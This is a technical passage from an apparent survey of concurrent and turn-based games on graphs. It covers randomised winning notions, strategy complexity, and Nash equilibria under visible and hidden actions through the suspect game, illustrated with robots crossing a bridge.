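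The equivalence holds for the coalition but not for its opponents. In *both waiting*, Adam wins the turn-based game by copying A's action, but B can't do this in the concurrent game because it doesn't see A's action before choosing its own. To find out whether B can win, one builds a second turn-based game in which B's side reveals its action first. Avni and Murra show that the concurrent game is determined exactly when, for every way of dividing the agents into two coalitions, at least one coalition can win even if it reveals its action first. On the bridge, each robot loses from *both waiting* if it has to reveal its action first.

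The turn-based version has no more intermediate states than the original game has transitions, so it is only slightly bigger. Any algorithm for turn-based games can therefore also find the states from which a coalition in a concurrent game is certain to win.

Malvone and colleagues instead have the agents commit to strategies one at a time. They ask whether agent 0 has a strategy such that, for every strategy of agent 1, agent 2 has a strategy, and so on, so that the resulting play meets a parity goal. The even-numbered agents form one team, but each can adapt its strategy to those of all the agents before it. In an ordinary coalition, all members must commit to their strategies before the opponents respond, so there are only two stages however many agents there are. Deciding whether the even team wins is PSPACE-complete.

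### What chance can achieve

In *both waiting*, A can do much better with a randomised strategy. Suppose A goes with probability p at each step while both robots are waiting. If B always waits, A eventually crosses with probability one. If B goes at some step, A waits at that step with probability 1 − p, and then B crosses and A follows. Otherwise they crash. A therefore gets across with probability at least 1 − p, whatever B does.

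A can make this probability as close to 1 as it likes, but cannot make it equal to 1. If A has any chance of going at some step, B can wait until the first such step and then go, so a crash has positive probability. If A never has any chance of going, B can wait forever. Reducing the risk of a crash can also make A wait longer. With p = 1/100, A crosses with probability at least 99 percent, but if B never moves, A needs 100 steps on average.

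Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman distinguished three ways of winning such games in 1998. From a given state, a coalition wins

- *surely* if it has a strategy under which every possible play meets the goal;
- *almost surely* if it has a strategy that meets the goal with probability 1 against every behaviour of the others;
- *limit-surely* if, for every ε > 0, it has a strategy that meets the goal with probability at least 1 − ε against every behaviour of the others.

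Each notion is weaker than the one before it. Almost-sure winning needs one strategy that achieves probability 1, while limit-sure winning allows a different strategy for each ε. Randomisation does not help a team win surely, because replacing each random choice with one of its possible results gives a pure strategy that also wins.

In the repeated version of matching pennies, one agent wins as soon as the coins differ, and the two agents play another round whenever the coins match. If that agent tosses a fair coin in every round, it wins each round with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does. It loses only if the coins match forever, which has probability zero.

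| Situation | Surely | Almost surely | Limit-surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the bridge, in *B across* | yes | yes | yes |
| repeated matching pennies | no | yes | yes |
| A at the bridge, in *both waiting* | no | no | yes |
| one round of matching pennies | no | no | no |

In a single round of matching pennies, each agent can guarantee a probability of winning of 1/2 and no more. A side's value is the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee, or at least approach as closely as it likes. In *both waiting*, A's value is 1 and B's value for stopping A is 0. In 1998 Martin proved that the two sides' values always add up to 1, including in concurrent games, so randomisation restores determinacy for probabilities, though not for certainties.

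These definitions treat a coalition as one player that draws a joint action at random, since results on randomised strategies, including those in Chatterjee and Henzinger's survey, are usually about two players. A coalition with several members can only do this if they share a source of randomness that the opponent can't observe. Pure strategies don't require one. Suppose two members and one opponent each show a coin, and the coalition wins if its own two coins agree and the opponent's differs from them. With a shared coin toss, the members win with probability 1/2. If they toss separately, the best they can guarantee is 1/4.

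### Computing the almost-sure and limit-sure states

The algorithm for almost-sure reachability keeps a set Y of states that may still be winning, which at first contains every state. An action is acceptable in a state of Y if no reply can take the game out of Y. The coalition will choose at random among all its acceptable actions, so the algorithm checks whether this can bring it closer to the target. It starts a set X with the target states, then repeatedly adds each state of Y where, for every reply, some acceptable action leads into X. When X stops growing, it becomes the new Y, and the process repeats until Y no longer changes. In the final Y, the coalition never risks leaving Y and always has some chance of getting closer to the target, so it reaches the target with probability 1.

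For A on the bridge, all actions are acceptable in the first pass. *Both waiting* joins X because going makes progress if B waits, and waiting makes progress if B goes. Only *crash* drops out. In the second pass, going is no longer acceptable in *both waiting* because it could lead to *crash*. That leaves only waiting, which makes no progress if B waits too, so *both waiting* drops out. The three remaining states are the same ones from which A wins surely.

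For limit-sure winning, the coalition may take risks that are small compared with its chance of progress. *Turn-Based Qualitative Solution of Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) gives a test for this. A state passes if, for every number α, the coalition can choose probabilities for its actions so that, whatever the other players do, the probability of entering X is more than α times the probability of leaving Y. In *both waiting*, let Y be all states except *crash*, let X be the three states from which A wins surely, and suppose A goes with probability p. If B waits, A enters X with probability p and cannot leave Y. If B goes, A enters X with probability 1 − p and leaves Y with probability p, and the ratio (1 − p)/p exceeds α when p is below 1/(1 + α). Any positive p below that bound therefore passes the test, so A wins limit-surely from four of the five states.

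An algorithm can't try out every α, but it doesn't have to. Chatterjee and colleagues use a procedure that decides which actions should be likely and which should be rare. For *both waiting* it has four steps:

1. Waiting never leads to *crash*, so the procedure accepts it as a likely action.
2. Waiting makes progress if B goes, so it covers that reply.
3. Going is dangerous only if B goes, and step 2 covers that reply, so the procedure accepts going as a rare action.
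4. Going makes progress if B waits, so both of B's replies are now covered and the state passes.

The procedure ranks actions by the order of magnitude of their probabilities, without giving their values. It runs in polynomial time for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals. For parity goals, it nests in the same way as in the sure case.

### What winning strategies can cost

The probabilities A has to use can be extremely small. Suppose A must get past n bridges in a row. At each bridge, A moves on if exactly one robot goes, the robots crash if both go, and A returns to the first bridge if both wait. A wants to pass all the bridges with probability at least 1 − ε, and goes with a fixed probability at each bridge.

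At the last bridge, B can wait for A to arrive and then go, so A may go there with probability at most ε. B can also go at the second-to-last bridge and then wait at the last one. Each attempt then gets past the last bridge with probability at most ε, and for crashes to be rare in comparison, A may go at the second-to-last bridge with probability only about ε². One bridge earlier, A still has to get past two bridges where it seldom goes, with a combined probability of about ε³, so it may go with probability only about ε⁴. The exponent doubles with each earlier bridge, so at the first of n bridges, A may go with probability only about ε raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. With ten bridges and ε = 1/100, this is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so if B always waits, A will practically never get past the first bridge.

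Kristoffer Hansen, Michal Koucký and Peter Bro Miltersen proved in 2009 that memoryless strategies cannot avoid such doubly exponentially small probabilities in a game of this shape. They also proved that no reachability game needs probabilities much smaller than these. The number of digits in these probabilities grows exponentially with the number of states, so writing down a strategy's probabilities can take exponentially longer than deciding that a strategy exists. The rankings of actions still describe the strategy briefly. A limit-sure guarantee is therefore useful to a designer only if the particular game allows moderate probabilities, as the single bridge does.

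Other goals also require unlimited memory. Suppose the bridge game starts over each time A gets across, and A must get across infinitely often. If A goes with the same probability p in every round, B can cause a crash with probability p each time, so a crash eventually happens with probability 1. The same is true of any strategy with finite memory, because it uses only finitely many probabilities, and the risk per round can't fall below the smallest positive one. A can keep the total risk to at most ε by accepting a risk of ε/2 in the first round, ε/4 in the second, ε/8 in the third and so on, but then it has to count the rounds without limit. If B never goes first, A's k-th crossing takes 2ᵏ/ε steps on average.

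Chatterjee and Henzinger list the kinds of strategy that suffice for each goal:

| Goal | To win surely | To win almost surely | To win limit-surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | pure, memoryless | pure, memoryless | pure, memoryless |
| Reachability, co-Büchi | pure, memoryless | randomised, memoryless | randomised, memoryless |
| Büchi | pure, memoryless | randomised, memoryless | randomised, infinite memory |
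| Parity | pure, memoryless | randomised, infinite memory | randomised, infinite memory |
| Muller | pure, finite memory | randomised, infinite memory | randomised, infinite memory |

No finite-state machine can carry out a strategy with infinite memory, so such a strategy is not a controller in the sense of the previous sections. A designer who wants a finite-state controller for a parity goal can always aim for sure winning. As the first column shows, whenever the coalition can win surely, it can do so with a pure strategy that depends only on the current state.

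### How hard it is to decide who wins

In the next table, coNP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proof of a "no" answer, just as NP is for "yes" answers. EXPSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using exponential memory. The last column gives the complexity of deciding whether the coalition's value is at least a given number. All entries assume that the input is the full table of transitions. They come from the survey by Chatterjee and Henzinger, except the entry for winning surely with a parity goal.

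| Goal | Surely | Almost surely or limit-surely | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi | P | P | PSPACE |
| Parity | P (November 2026) | NP ∩ coNP | PSPACE |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |

Values are hard to compute partly because they can be irrational even when every number in the game is rational, so an algorithm can't always output them as fractions. The Muller row applies to lists that describe their sets compactly, for example with colours that many states share. Florian Horn proved in 2008 that sure winning is in P if the list gives every set state by state.

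The parity entry matters most for synthesis, because every LTL goal becomes a parity goal in the product game. For decades nobody could place parity games in P. From 1998, when Marcin Jurdziński proved it, the best classification was UP ∩ coUP, a class inside NP ∩ coNP in which each answer has exactly one valid proof. Parity games are in NP ∩ coNP because the winner of a turn-based game, whichever side it is, has a memoryless winning strategy. That strategy fits in a short table, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the winner still took much longer, even with the fastest algorithms. Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, reduced the running time to about n^(log e + 6) for n states and e priorities. This is nearly polynomial, since the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of priorities.

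*Attractors Is All You Need* (Van der Heijden, 2025) presented an algorithm for parity games that runs in time n² · (n + m), but eleven months later *Lasso Games* (2026) still placed parity games in NP ∩ coNP. In early October, *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced, listed quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games and the related mean-payoff and stochastic games.

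The step to P comes from these stochastic games. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are turn-based games where chance decides some of the transitions. Parity games reduce to games of this kind in two steps, both of which Chatterjee and Henzinger cite:

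1. Turn the parity game into a mean-payoff game, where Eve wants a high average reward per step. Even priorities earn rewards and odd priorities cost penalties. The amounts grow so steeply with the importance of the priority that the most important recurring one decides whether the average is positive or negative.
2. Turn the mean-payoff game into a stochastic reachability game. At every step there is a tiny chance that the game stops, and the current reward determines how likely it is to stop in a target state. A better average reward then means a higher probability of reaching the target.

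The rewards and probabilities in these games are extreme, but each can be written with polynomially many digits, so both steps take polynomial time. Together with the algorithm that Kalai reports, they place parity games in P. The construction with Eve and Adam extends this result to concurrent games in which the coalition has to win surely.

Deciding limit-sure winning for parity goals is also in P if the number of actions available in each state stays below a fixed bound, as it does for robots that can only go or wait. This follows from a reduction by Chatterjee and colleagues, which replaces each state of a concurrent parity game with a turn-based game where one side proposes how to rank its actions and the other side challenges the proposal. The size of this replacement is exponential in the number of actions available in the state, but it doesn't depend on the number of states.

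## When every agent has its own goal: finding an equilibrium

A winning strategy has to work even if the other agents act in ways that help none of them, as when robot B gives up its own crossing to stop A. When every agent has its own goal, a designer can instead look for a plan that no agent would benefit from leaving.

### Nash equilibrium with yes-or-no goals

A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent. From a given starting state, it produces exactly one play, called its outcome. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can get a better result by changing only its own strategy. With yes-or-no goals, a winning agent has nothing to gain, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when each losing agent would still lose whatever strategy it switched to.

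If both robots want to get across, the plan in which A goes first and B follows is an equilibrium, because both win. Every pure equilibrium in this game gets both robots across, because in any other outcome at least one robot could have done better by changing its own plan. If they crash, either could have waited at that step and followed later. If both wait forever, either could go, and if only one crosses, the other could follow.

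Now suppose A wants to cross first, while B still only wants to get across. The plan in which A goes first is still an equilibrium, but so is the plan in which B goes at the first step and A follows. A loses under the second plan, but its only alternative at the first step is to go too, which causes a crash.

An equilibrium can be bad for every agent. Suppose two robots both want to move a crate that is too heavy for either to move alone. If neither ever pushes, both lose, and neither can change that by acting alone. Doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, even though both robots would win by pushing together.

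A designer therefore rarely wants just any equilibrium. In the constrained equilibrium problem, the designer specifies for each agent whether it must win, must lose or may do either, and asks whether some Nash equilibrium meets these requirements.

### Holding agents to a plan with threats

A losing agent follows the plan only if deviating would not help it, and the other agents can often ensure this. Suppose the game is in a state s, where agent A can stay or move to a state t. At t, agent C moves the game to a or b, where it remains forever. A wants to reach a, and C wants the game never to leave s. If C's strategy is to choose b at t, A loses whether it stays or leaves, so the profile in which A stays forever is an equilibrium, and C wins. If C's strategy were to choose a at t, A would leave.

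The same idea works with any number of agents. They agree on a play, and each follows its part for as long as the others do. If one agent deviates, the others form a coalition whose only aim is to make it fail, which gives a zero-sum game of the kind in the previous section. The agreed play is the outcome of an equilibrium if the coalition wins this game from every position to which an agent that loses on the agreed play could divert it. *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2009) uses these threat strategies, also known as trigger strategies, and traces them to the folk theorems. Those theorems describe which outcomes agents can sustain when they play the same game repeatedly.

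In *Nash Equilibria in Games over Graphs Equipped with a Communication Mechanism*, Bouyer and Thomasset (2019) divide computing an equilibrium into three tasks: finding a good play, detecting departures from it and identifying the agent responsible, and punishing that agent. Identifying the agent is trivial in a turn-based game, because at most one agent has a choice in each state.

### Turn-based games always have a pure equilibrium

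Every turn-based game with goals from the six families has a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof combines threats with determinacy, the fact that in a turn-based game either an agent can force its goal or the others can stop it. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) uses the same approach for a much wider class of preferences. For yes-or-no goals it goes as follows:

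1. Each agent plays arbitrarily until the play reaches a point from which it can force its goal. From then on, it uses a strategy that does so. This produces some play π.
2. If any agent departs from π, the others do their best to stop it.
3. Suppose agent i loses π. Then π never reached a point from which i could force its goal, since otherwise i would have won.
4. Suppose i departs from π at a state where it has the choice. The next state cannot be one from which i can force its goal, because then i could have forced it already by moving there.
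5. By determinacy, the others can stop i from the new state, so i loses again.

Step 4 fails in concurrent games because an agent that cannot force its goal against every behaviour of the others may still reach it against the particular actions the plan assigns to them. This is why matching pennies has no pure equilibrium.

The bridge gives a stronger example if B's only goal is to stop A from crossing. Under any pure profile that starts in *both waiting*, if A crosses, B would have done better by copying A's actions, and if A does not cross, A would have done better by doing the opposite of B. Randomised strategies do not give an equilibrium either. As the previous section showed, A can make its probability of crossing as close to 1 as it likes, whatever B does, so in an equilibrium this probability would have to be exactly 1. But no strategy of A achieves 1 against every behaviour, so B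 could always switch to a strategy that gives it some chance of success. Nash's theorem does not apply because it guarantees an equilibrium in randomised strategies only for games with finitely many strategies.

Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, note that approximate equilibria exist for concurrent games with reachability goals. For every ε > 0, there is a strategy profile in which no agent can raise its probability of winning by ε or more by changing only its own strategy.

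Alluwaym and colleagues study how much memory equilibria need in turn-based games. Threats normally require memory, because the response depends on who deviated as well as on the current state. They prove that when all goals are reachability, safety, Büchi or co-Büchi goals, in any combination, some equilibrium uses only memoryless randomised strategies, and they compute one in polynomial time. Without randomisation this can fail. In their example, six agents stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour at each step. Three alternate agents want the token to get beyond their immediate neighbours, the other three want to keep it within theirs, and no pure memoryless profile is an equilibrium from every starting position. Memory is also necessary in general for the constrained problem, where the designer wants particular agents to win.

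### When nobody sees who left

Concurrent games pose a further difficulty once a second agent can leave s. Suppose A and B each choose to stay or leave. If both stay, the game remains in s; otherwise it moves to t, where C again chooses between a and b. A wants to reach a, B wants to reach b, and C wants the game never to leave s. This game has four states and eight transitions.

In one plan, A and B stay forever, so only C wins. If the agents see each other's actions, C can threaten to choose b if A leaves and a if B leaves. Neither then gains by leaving, so the plan is an equilibrium.

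If the agents see only states, C reaches t without knowing who left. Its strategy must make a definite choice after the history s, t. If it chooses a, A gains by leaving at the first step, and if it chooses b, B does. Making the choice depend on how long the game stayed in s doesn't help, because for any length the choice favours either A or B. The plan is therefore not an equilibrium, although C could punish either agent if it knew which one had left.

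The game has other equilibria when actions are hidden. For example, A leaves at once and C always chooses a at t. B cannot prevent this, and C has already lost by the time the game reaches t. But C wins only if nobody ever leaves, so C loses in every equilibrium with hidden actions. The answer to the constrained problem "is there an equilibrium in which C wins?" is therefore yes with visible actions and no with hidden ones.

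Hidden actions matter in this way only when there are at least three agents. With two, each knows whether it kept to the plan itself, so the other must have caused any unexpected state. With more agents, hidden actions are often the realistic assumption. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) gives the example of a wireless network, where a device may observe the total load without knowing how much each of the others contributes. This goes further than hiding actions, because in the game with C the agents always know the current state and are uncertain only about who caused it.

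Hiding actions can remove equilibria but cannot add any. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) shows that every equilibrium in strategies based on states corresponds to one in strategies based on actions. This holds because agents can ignore the actions they see, and an agent that deviates gains nothing from seeing actions if the other agents don't react to them.

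Gutierrez and colleagues also found that merging equivalent states can remove every equilibrium. Suppose the example had two copies of t, one for when B leaves alone and the other for when A leaves, with or without B. C's options are the same in both copies, but C can now tell from the state whether A left, so "all stay" is an equilibrium even with hidden actions. Verification software routinely merges such copies to save memory, which is safe for ordinary temporal properties because they hold in the merged system exactly if they hold in the original. Equilibria may not survive the merger. They give a game with three agents, much like this one, that has an equilibrium before it and none afterwards. Merging is safe if strategies depend on the actions instead of the states.

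Bouyer and Thomasset study cases between fully hidden and fully visible actions, where agents see the actions of their neighbours in a communication network and can send messages along it. In their example, agents 0 and 1 have to punish anyone who deviates from an agreed play. Agents 2, 3 and 4 would each gain from an unpunished deviation, and each requires a different punishment. In one network, agent 0 sees agent 4's actions and agent 4 sees agent 3's, but nobody sees agent 2's. The plan is still an equilibrium, because agent 4 reports a deviation by agent 3 to agent 0, who passes the report on to agent 1. If no report arrives, agent 2 must have deviated. In another network, agents 0 and 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 or agent 3 deviated, so the plan fails.

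They prove that agents never need more elaborate messages than these, in which the neighbours of the departing agent report its departure and the others pass the report on. In the game with C, a single link that lets C see A's actions is enough. If the game moves to t although A stayed, C can infer that B left.

### The suspect game

When actions are hidden, the agents may have to punish several suspects at once. Bouyer and colleagues turn the search for such punishments into another turn-based game between Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a given play π is the outcome of an equilibrium, and Adam tries to refute it by finding a departure from π that benefits the agent who makes it.

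Each position in which Eve moves consists of a state s of the original game and a set P of suspects. At the start, P contains all agents. Each round has three steps:

1. Eve proposes a joint move m, with one action for every agent.
2. Adam sees m and picks the next state s′. If s′ is the state to which m leads, Adam obeys Eve.
3. The new set of suspects consists of those agents in P that could have caused the move to s′ by changing only their own action in m.

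If Adam obeys, no agent needs to have changed anything, so the suspects stay the same. If he doesn't, every agent that could not have produced s′ alone drops out. Agents that drop out never return, so the set of suspects eventually stops changing.

Eve wins if every agent that loses π and remains a suspect forever also loses the sequence of states that Adam picked. The condition leaves out agents that win π because they have no reason to deviate from it. If no suspects remain, Eve wins, because at least two agents would have had to deviate to produce that sequence, and a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one agent changing its strategy at a time.

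To test "all stay" with hidden actions, let π be the play that remains in s, which A and B lose.

| State and suspects | Eve proposes | Adam picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s; A, B, C | A and B stay | s | s, with the same suspects |
| s; A, B, C | A and B stay | t | t, with suspects A and B |
| s; A, B, C | A and B stay | a or b | no suspects left, so Eve wins |
| t; A, B | C chooses a | a | A is a suspect and reaches its target, so Eve loses |
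| t; A, B | C chooses b | b | B is a suspect and reaches its target, so Eve loses |
| t; A, B | C chooses a | b | no suspects left, so Eve wins |

The second row shows how the set of suspects shrinks. Either A or B could have caused the move to t by leaving, but C has only one action in s, so C is no longer a suspect. In t, Eve has to choose for C, and Adam wins by obeying her. Adam can therefore always win by picking t, so "all stay" is not the outcome of an equilibrium.

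With the two copies of t, Eve now wins whichever copy Adam picks. If he picks the copy for when A leaves, A is the only suspect, so Eve proposes that C choose b, and A loses. If he picks the other copy, B is the only suspect, so Eve proposes that C choose a.

The suspect game also confirms the equilibrium in which A leaves at once and C chooses a. Here B and C lose π. If Adam responds to Eve's first proposal by staying in s, the only suspect is A, which cannot gain by deviating because it already wins π. If Adam picks b when Eve proposes a, the only suspect is C, which has already lost because the game has visited t.

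When actions are visible, a variant called the deviator game can be used, which *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) introduced. Adam replies to Eve's joint move with another joint move instead of a state, and the position records which agents have deviated. In the example, Adam would have to reveal whether A or B deviated, and Eve could then choose the right punishment. For turn-based games, Brice uses a similar game between players called Prover and Challenger.

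### Why the suspect game gives the right answer

Bouyer and colleagues prove that a play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium from s exactly if the suspect game has a play ρ that starts in s with all agents as suspects and satisfies three conditions:

1. The states of ρ, without the suspects, form the play π.
2. Adam obeys Eve throughout ρ.
3. At every point of ρ, Eve has a strategy that wins if Adam starts to disobey.

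Suppose first that a profile σ is an equilibrium with outcome π. Eve can always propose the joint move that σ prescribes after the states visited so far. Consider any play in which she does this, and any agent i that remains a suspect forever. At every step, i has an action that, together with the others' prescribed actions, leads to the state Adam picked. These actions form a strategy for i, and if i used it while the others kept to σ, the outcome would be Adam's sequence of states. Because σ is an equilibrium, i loses on this sequence if it loses on π, so Eve wins.

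For the other direction, suppose that ρ and Eve's strategies exist. Eve follows ρ while Adam obeys, and if he stops obeying, she switches to the winning strategy for that point. Each agent uses the states visited so far to work out which position the suspect game would have reached if Adam had picked them, then plays its own action from Eve's next proposal. All agents see the same states, so they agree on the position without communicating. If all of them follow these strategies, the outcome is π. If only agent i departs, it remains a suspect throughout, because it caused every unexpected state by itself. Eve's strategy wins, so if i loses π, it also loses the new play.

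The agents don't need to find out who deviated, because Eve's strategy prescribes a joint move that works against every remaining suspect. Innocent agents play their parts of that move even if they are suspects themselves.

For Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller goals, the third condition simplifies to requiring that ρ stay among the positions from which Eve can win, because the beginning of a play does not affect whether these goals are met. For reachability and safety goals, the beginning can matter. For example, once every losing agent with a safety goal has entered a forbidden state, no departure can help any of them, and the play may continue anywhere.

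The proof requires pure strategies and deterministic transitions. If agents chose their actions at random, an unexpected state might be due to chance, so it would no longer show that an agent had deviated from its strategy or which agents could have done so.

### How large the suspect game is

The suspect game could have a position for every pair of a state and a set of agents. Since 20 agents form more than a million sets, the number of positions might seem to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

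Bouyer and colleagues show that the number of reachable positions is nevertheless polynomial in the size of the original game. Let u be the state where Adam first disobeys. Every remaining suspect must have had at least two actions in u, since otherwise it could not have changed anything. If there are p suspects, the transition table therefore lists at least 2ᵖ joint moves for u. All later sets of suspects are subsets of these p agents, so at most 2ᵖ sets can arise after Adam disobeys in u, which is no more than the number of transitions from u.

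Let the original game have n states and m transitions. A position of the suspect game consists of a set of suspects and either a state, when it is Eve's turn, or a state and a joint move, when it is Adam's. Each set of suspects therefore appears in at most n + m positions. Summing over all states u and adding the positions before anyone departs gives at most (n + m)(m + 1) positions in total.

In turn-based games, an unexpected state leaves at most one suspect, the agent whose turn it was. With 20 agents, the set of suspects therefore has only 22 possible values.

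The positions and moves of the suspect game do not depend on the play π, and Bhaduri points out that Eve's winning condition depends only on which agents lose π. An algorithm can therefore build the suspect game once, use it to test many plays, and solve it again only when the set of losing agents changes.

### Why plays that end in a loop are enough

There are still infinitely many plays to test, but Bouyer and colleagues show that it suffices to consider those with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. If a game with n states has an equilibrium, it also has one with the same winners whose outcome has this form, with the beginning and the loop each of length at most n².

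The proof builds the new play from the outcome ρ of the original equilibrium. The beginning of the new play visits the states of ρ in order of first appearance. On the way to each new state, it copies transitions from ρ, skips detours, and passes only through states it has already visited. No state repeats between one new state and the next, so the path has at most 1 + n(n − 1)/2 steps. The loop is built in the same way from an infinite suffix of ρ that contains only the states that recur infinitely often. Connecting the beginning to the loop and closing the loop adds a few steps, but each part still stays within n².

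The new play visits the same states as ρ, and the same states infinitely often, so the same agents win under each of the six families of goals. Each position on the new play corresponds to a position on ρ with the same current state and the same set of states already visited. The agents respond to a departure from the new play as they would have at the corresponding position on ρ. If an agent gained by leaving the new play, it would therefore also have gained by leaving ρ, which is impossible because ρ is the outcome of an equilibrium.

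The loop may have to pass through a state more than once. In the patrol example, a robot that visits the left and right places infinitely often has to return to the centre between them, so the shortest loop passes through the centre twice. With more places around the centre, it passes through the centre once for each. In the bridge example, A crosses first and B follows, and the loop is then the single state *both across*.

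An agent's controller can follow an agreed play of this form with a bounded counter. The controllers described earlier for LTL goals also keep a flag recording which agent has deviated, which they can do because they read every joint move. If actions are hidden, a controller can instead store the current set of suspects, along with any memory that Eve's strategy needs.

The argument relies on goals that depend only on which states occur and which recur. Bouyer and colleagues instead consider goals that count visits, where an agent wants a play to visit one set of states exactly as often as another, with both numbers finite. The difference between the two numbers can act as a counter, and a game with two such counters can simulate any computer program. Bouyer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for all games with counting goals whether a Nash equilibrium exists.

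## How hard the search for an equilibrium is for each kind of goal

An algorithm can always solve the constrained equilibrium problem for the six families of goals, because it only has to test plays whose beginning and loop each have at most n² steps, where n is the number of states. Testing them one by one would take far too long. A graph with five states and two ways to continue from each has 2²⁵ beginnings of 25 steps, more than 33 million. With six states, there are 2³⁶ beginnings of 36 steps, almost 69 billion.

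Bouyer and colleagues determined how much better an algorithm can do. In the table, a losing suspect is an agent that loses in the agreed play and is still a suspect after someone departs from it. The last column gives Eve's task in the suspect game, which is to ensure that no agent gains by departing from the agreed play.

| Goal | Constrained equilibrium problem | What Eve must achieve after a departure |
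|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | no losing suspect reaches its target |
| Safety | NP-complete | every losing suspect enters a forbidden state or drops out |
| Büchi | P-complete | targets of losing suspects occur only finitely often |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | every losing suspect meets its unwanted states infinitely often or drops out |
| Parity | complete for P with one batch of NP questions | every losing suspect fails its parity goal or drops out |
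| Muller | PSPACE-complete | no losing suspect has the recurring set of states on its list |

The parity entry is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by submitting one batch of NP questions and receiving all the answers together. This class contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. All entries assume pure strategies, agents that see states but not actions, and an input that lists every transition. Shorter descriptions of the transitions make the problem harder.

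Deciding whether a coalition can win surely is in P for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals, and the polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai reports puts parity goals in P too. Of these five kinds of goal, only Büchi goals are known to keep the corresponding question about equilibria in P.

### Checking a proposed play

For reachability goals, the algorithm takes a proposed looping play and tests it in three steps:

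1. List the agents that lose the play, and reject it if the winners and losers don't match the designer's requirements.
2. In the suspect game, compute the positions from which Eve can keep every losing suspect from reaching its target.
3. Accept the play if it stays within these positions while Adam obeys.

Eve's original condition concerns only agents that remain suspects forever, while step 2 applies to every position along the way, but the two conditions have the same winning positions. If the game reaches the target of a losing suspect, Adam can obey Eve from then on, so the set of suspects stays the same and that agent has gained by departing. If the game never reaches such a target, no losing agent that remains a suspect has reached its target. Step 2 is therefore a safety game, which the deletion algorithm solves in linear time. Since the suspect game has polynomial size, the whole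 test takes polynomial time, and the problem is in NP.

On the bridge, suppose again that A wants to cross first and B wants to get across at some point. A's target is *A across*, and B's target consists of *B across* and *both across*. To find out whether A can win and B lose in an equilibrium, take the play in which A goes and B waits forever. Only B loses it, so Eve has to keep the game out of *B across* and *both across* while B is a suspect. She cannot do this from *A across*, because B can follow at any time. She then loses from *both waiting* too, whatever she proposes:

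| Eve proposes | Adam picks | Why Eve loses |
|---|---|---|
| both wait | *B across* | B could have gone, and B has reached its target |
| only A goes | *A across* | Eve loses from *A across* |
| only B goes | *B across* | B has reached its target |
| both go | *A across* | B could have waited, and Eve loses from *A across* |

The algorithm rejects the play because it starts in a position from which Eve loses. It would also reject every other play that B loses, because Eve's task depends only on who loses, and she would have more to prevent if A lost too. B therefore gets across in every pure equilibrium.

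The plan in which B goes first and A follows passes the test. A is the only loser, and Eve proposes that B goes while A waits. If Adam obeys, the game can no longer reach *A across*. If he picks *crash*, A is a suspect but will never reach its target. If he picks *both waiting*, only B could have caused it, and B has no reason to deviate from a play it wins.

### Why finding the play is hard

Bouyer and colleagues prove hardness with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers several ways to satisfy it. An example is

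(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂).

The corresponding game has a navigator, which makes all the choices, and one agent for each clause. From the starting state, the navigator moves to state x₁ or ¬x₁, which sets x₁ to true or false. It then moves to x₂ or ¬x₂, where the game stays forever. Each clause agent's target is the set of states that make its clause true, so the agent for C₁ needs the game to visit x₁ or x₂, and the agent for C₂ needs it to visit ¬x₁ or x₂.

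| Route | C₁: x₁ or x₂ | C₂: not x₁ or x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | wins | wins |
| x₁, ¬x₂ | wins | loses |
| ¬x₁, x₂ | wins | wins |
| ¬x₁, ¬x₂ | loses | wins |

Bhaduri uses the same construction but makes every state a target of the navigator, so the navigator always wins. The clause agents never have a choice, so no agent can gain by deviating and every strategy profile is an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which both clause agents win therefore exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The formula in this example is satisfiable, because both clause agents win on any route through x₂.

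With k variables, the game has only 2k + 1 states and 4k transitions, but 2ᵏ routes. With 30 variables, it has 61 states, 120 transitions and more than a billion routes. A fast algorithm exists when clauses have two parts, as in the example, but with three parts the satisfiability problem is NP-complete, and so is the search for the equilibrium.

The agents in this game have no conflict and never act simultaneously. The problem is hard because one play must suit many agents, so deciding whether all agents can succeed together is already NP-complete for reachability goals. For safety goals, Bouyer and colleagues use the same graph, give each clause agent the goal of avoiding the states that make its clause true, and ask whether there is an equilibrium in which all clause agents lose.

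Deciding whether a concurrent game has any equilibrium is no easier than deciding whether it has one that meets the designer's requirements. To show this for reachability goals, Bouyer and colleagues add a round of matching pennies before the game for each agent that must win. Each of these agents plays its round against the same extra agent, D. If the agent wins the round, the game ends and the agent has met its goal. If D wins, the game goes on to the next round, or after the last round to the original starting state, which is D's target. An equilibrium cannot end in one of these rounds, because D could have shown the other side of the coin. It also cannot continue to a play in which one of these agents loses, because that agent could have ended the game by showing the other side in its own round. The new game therefore has an equilibrium exactly if the original game has one in which all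 these agents win.

### Why Büchi goals are easier

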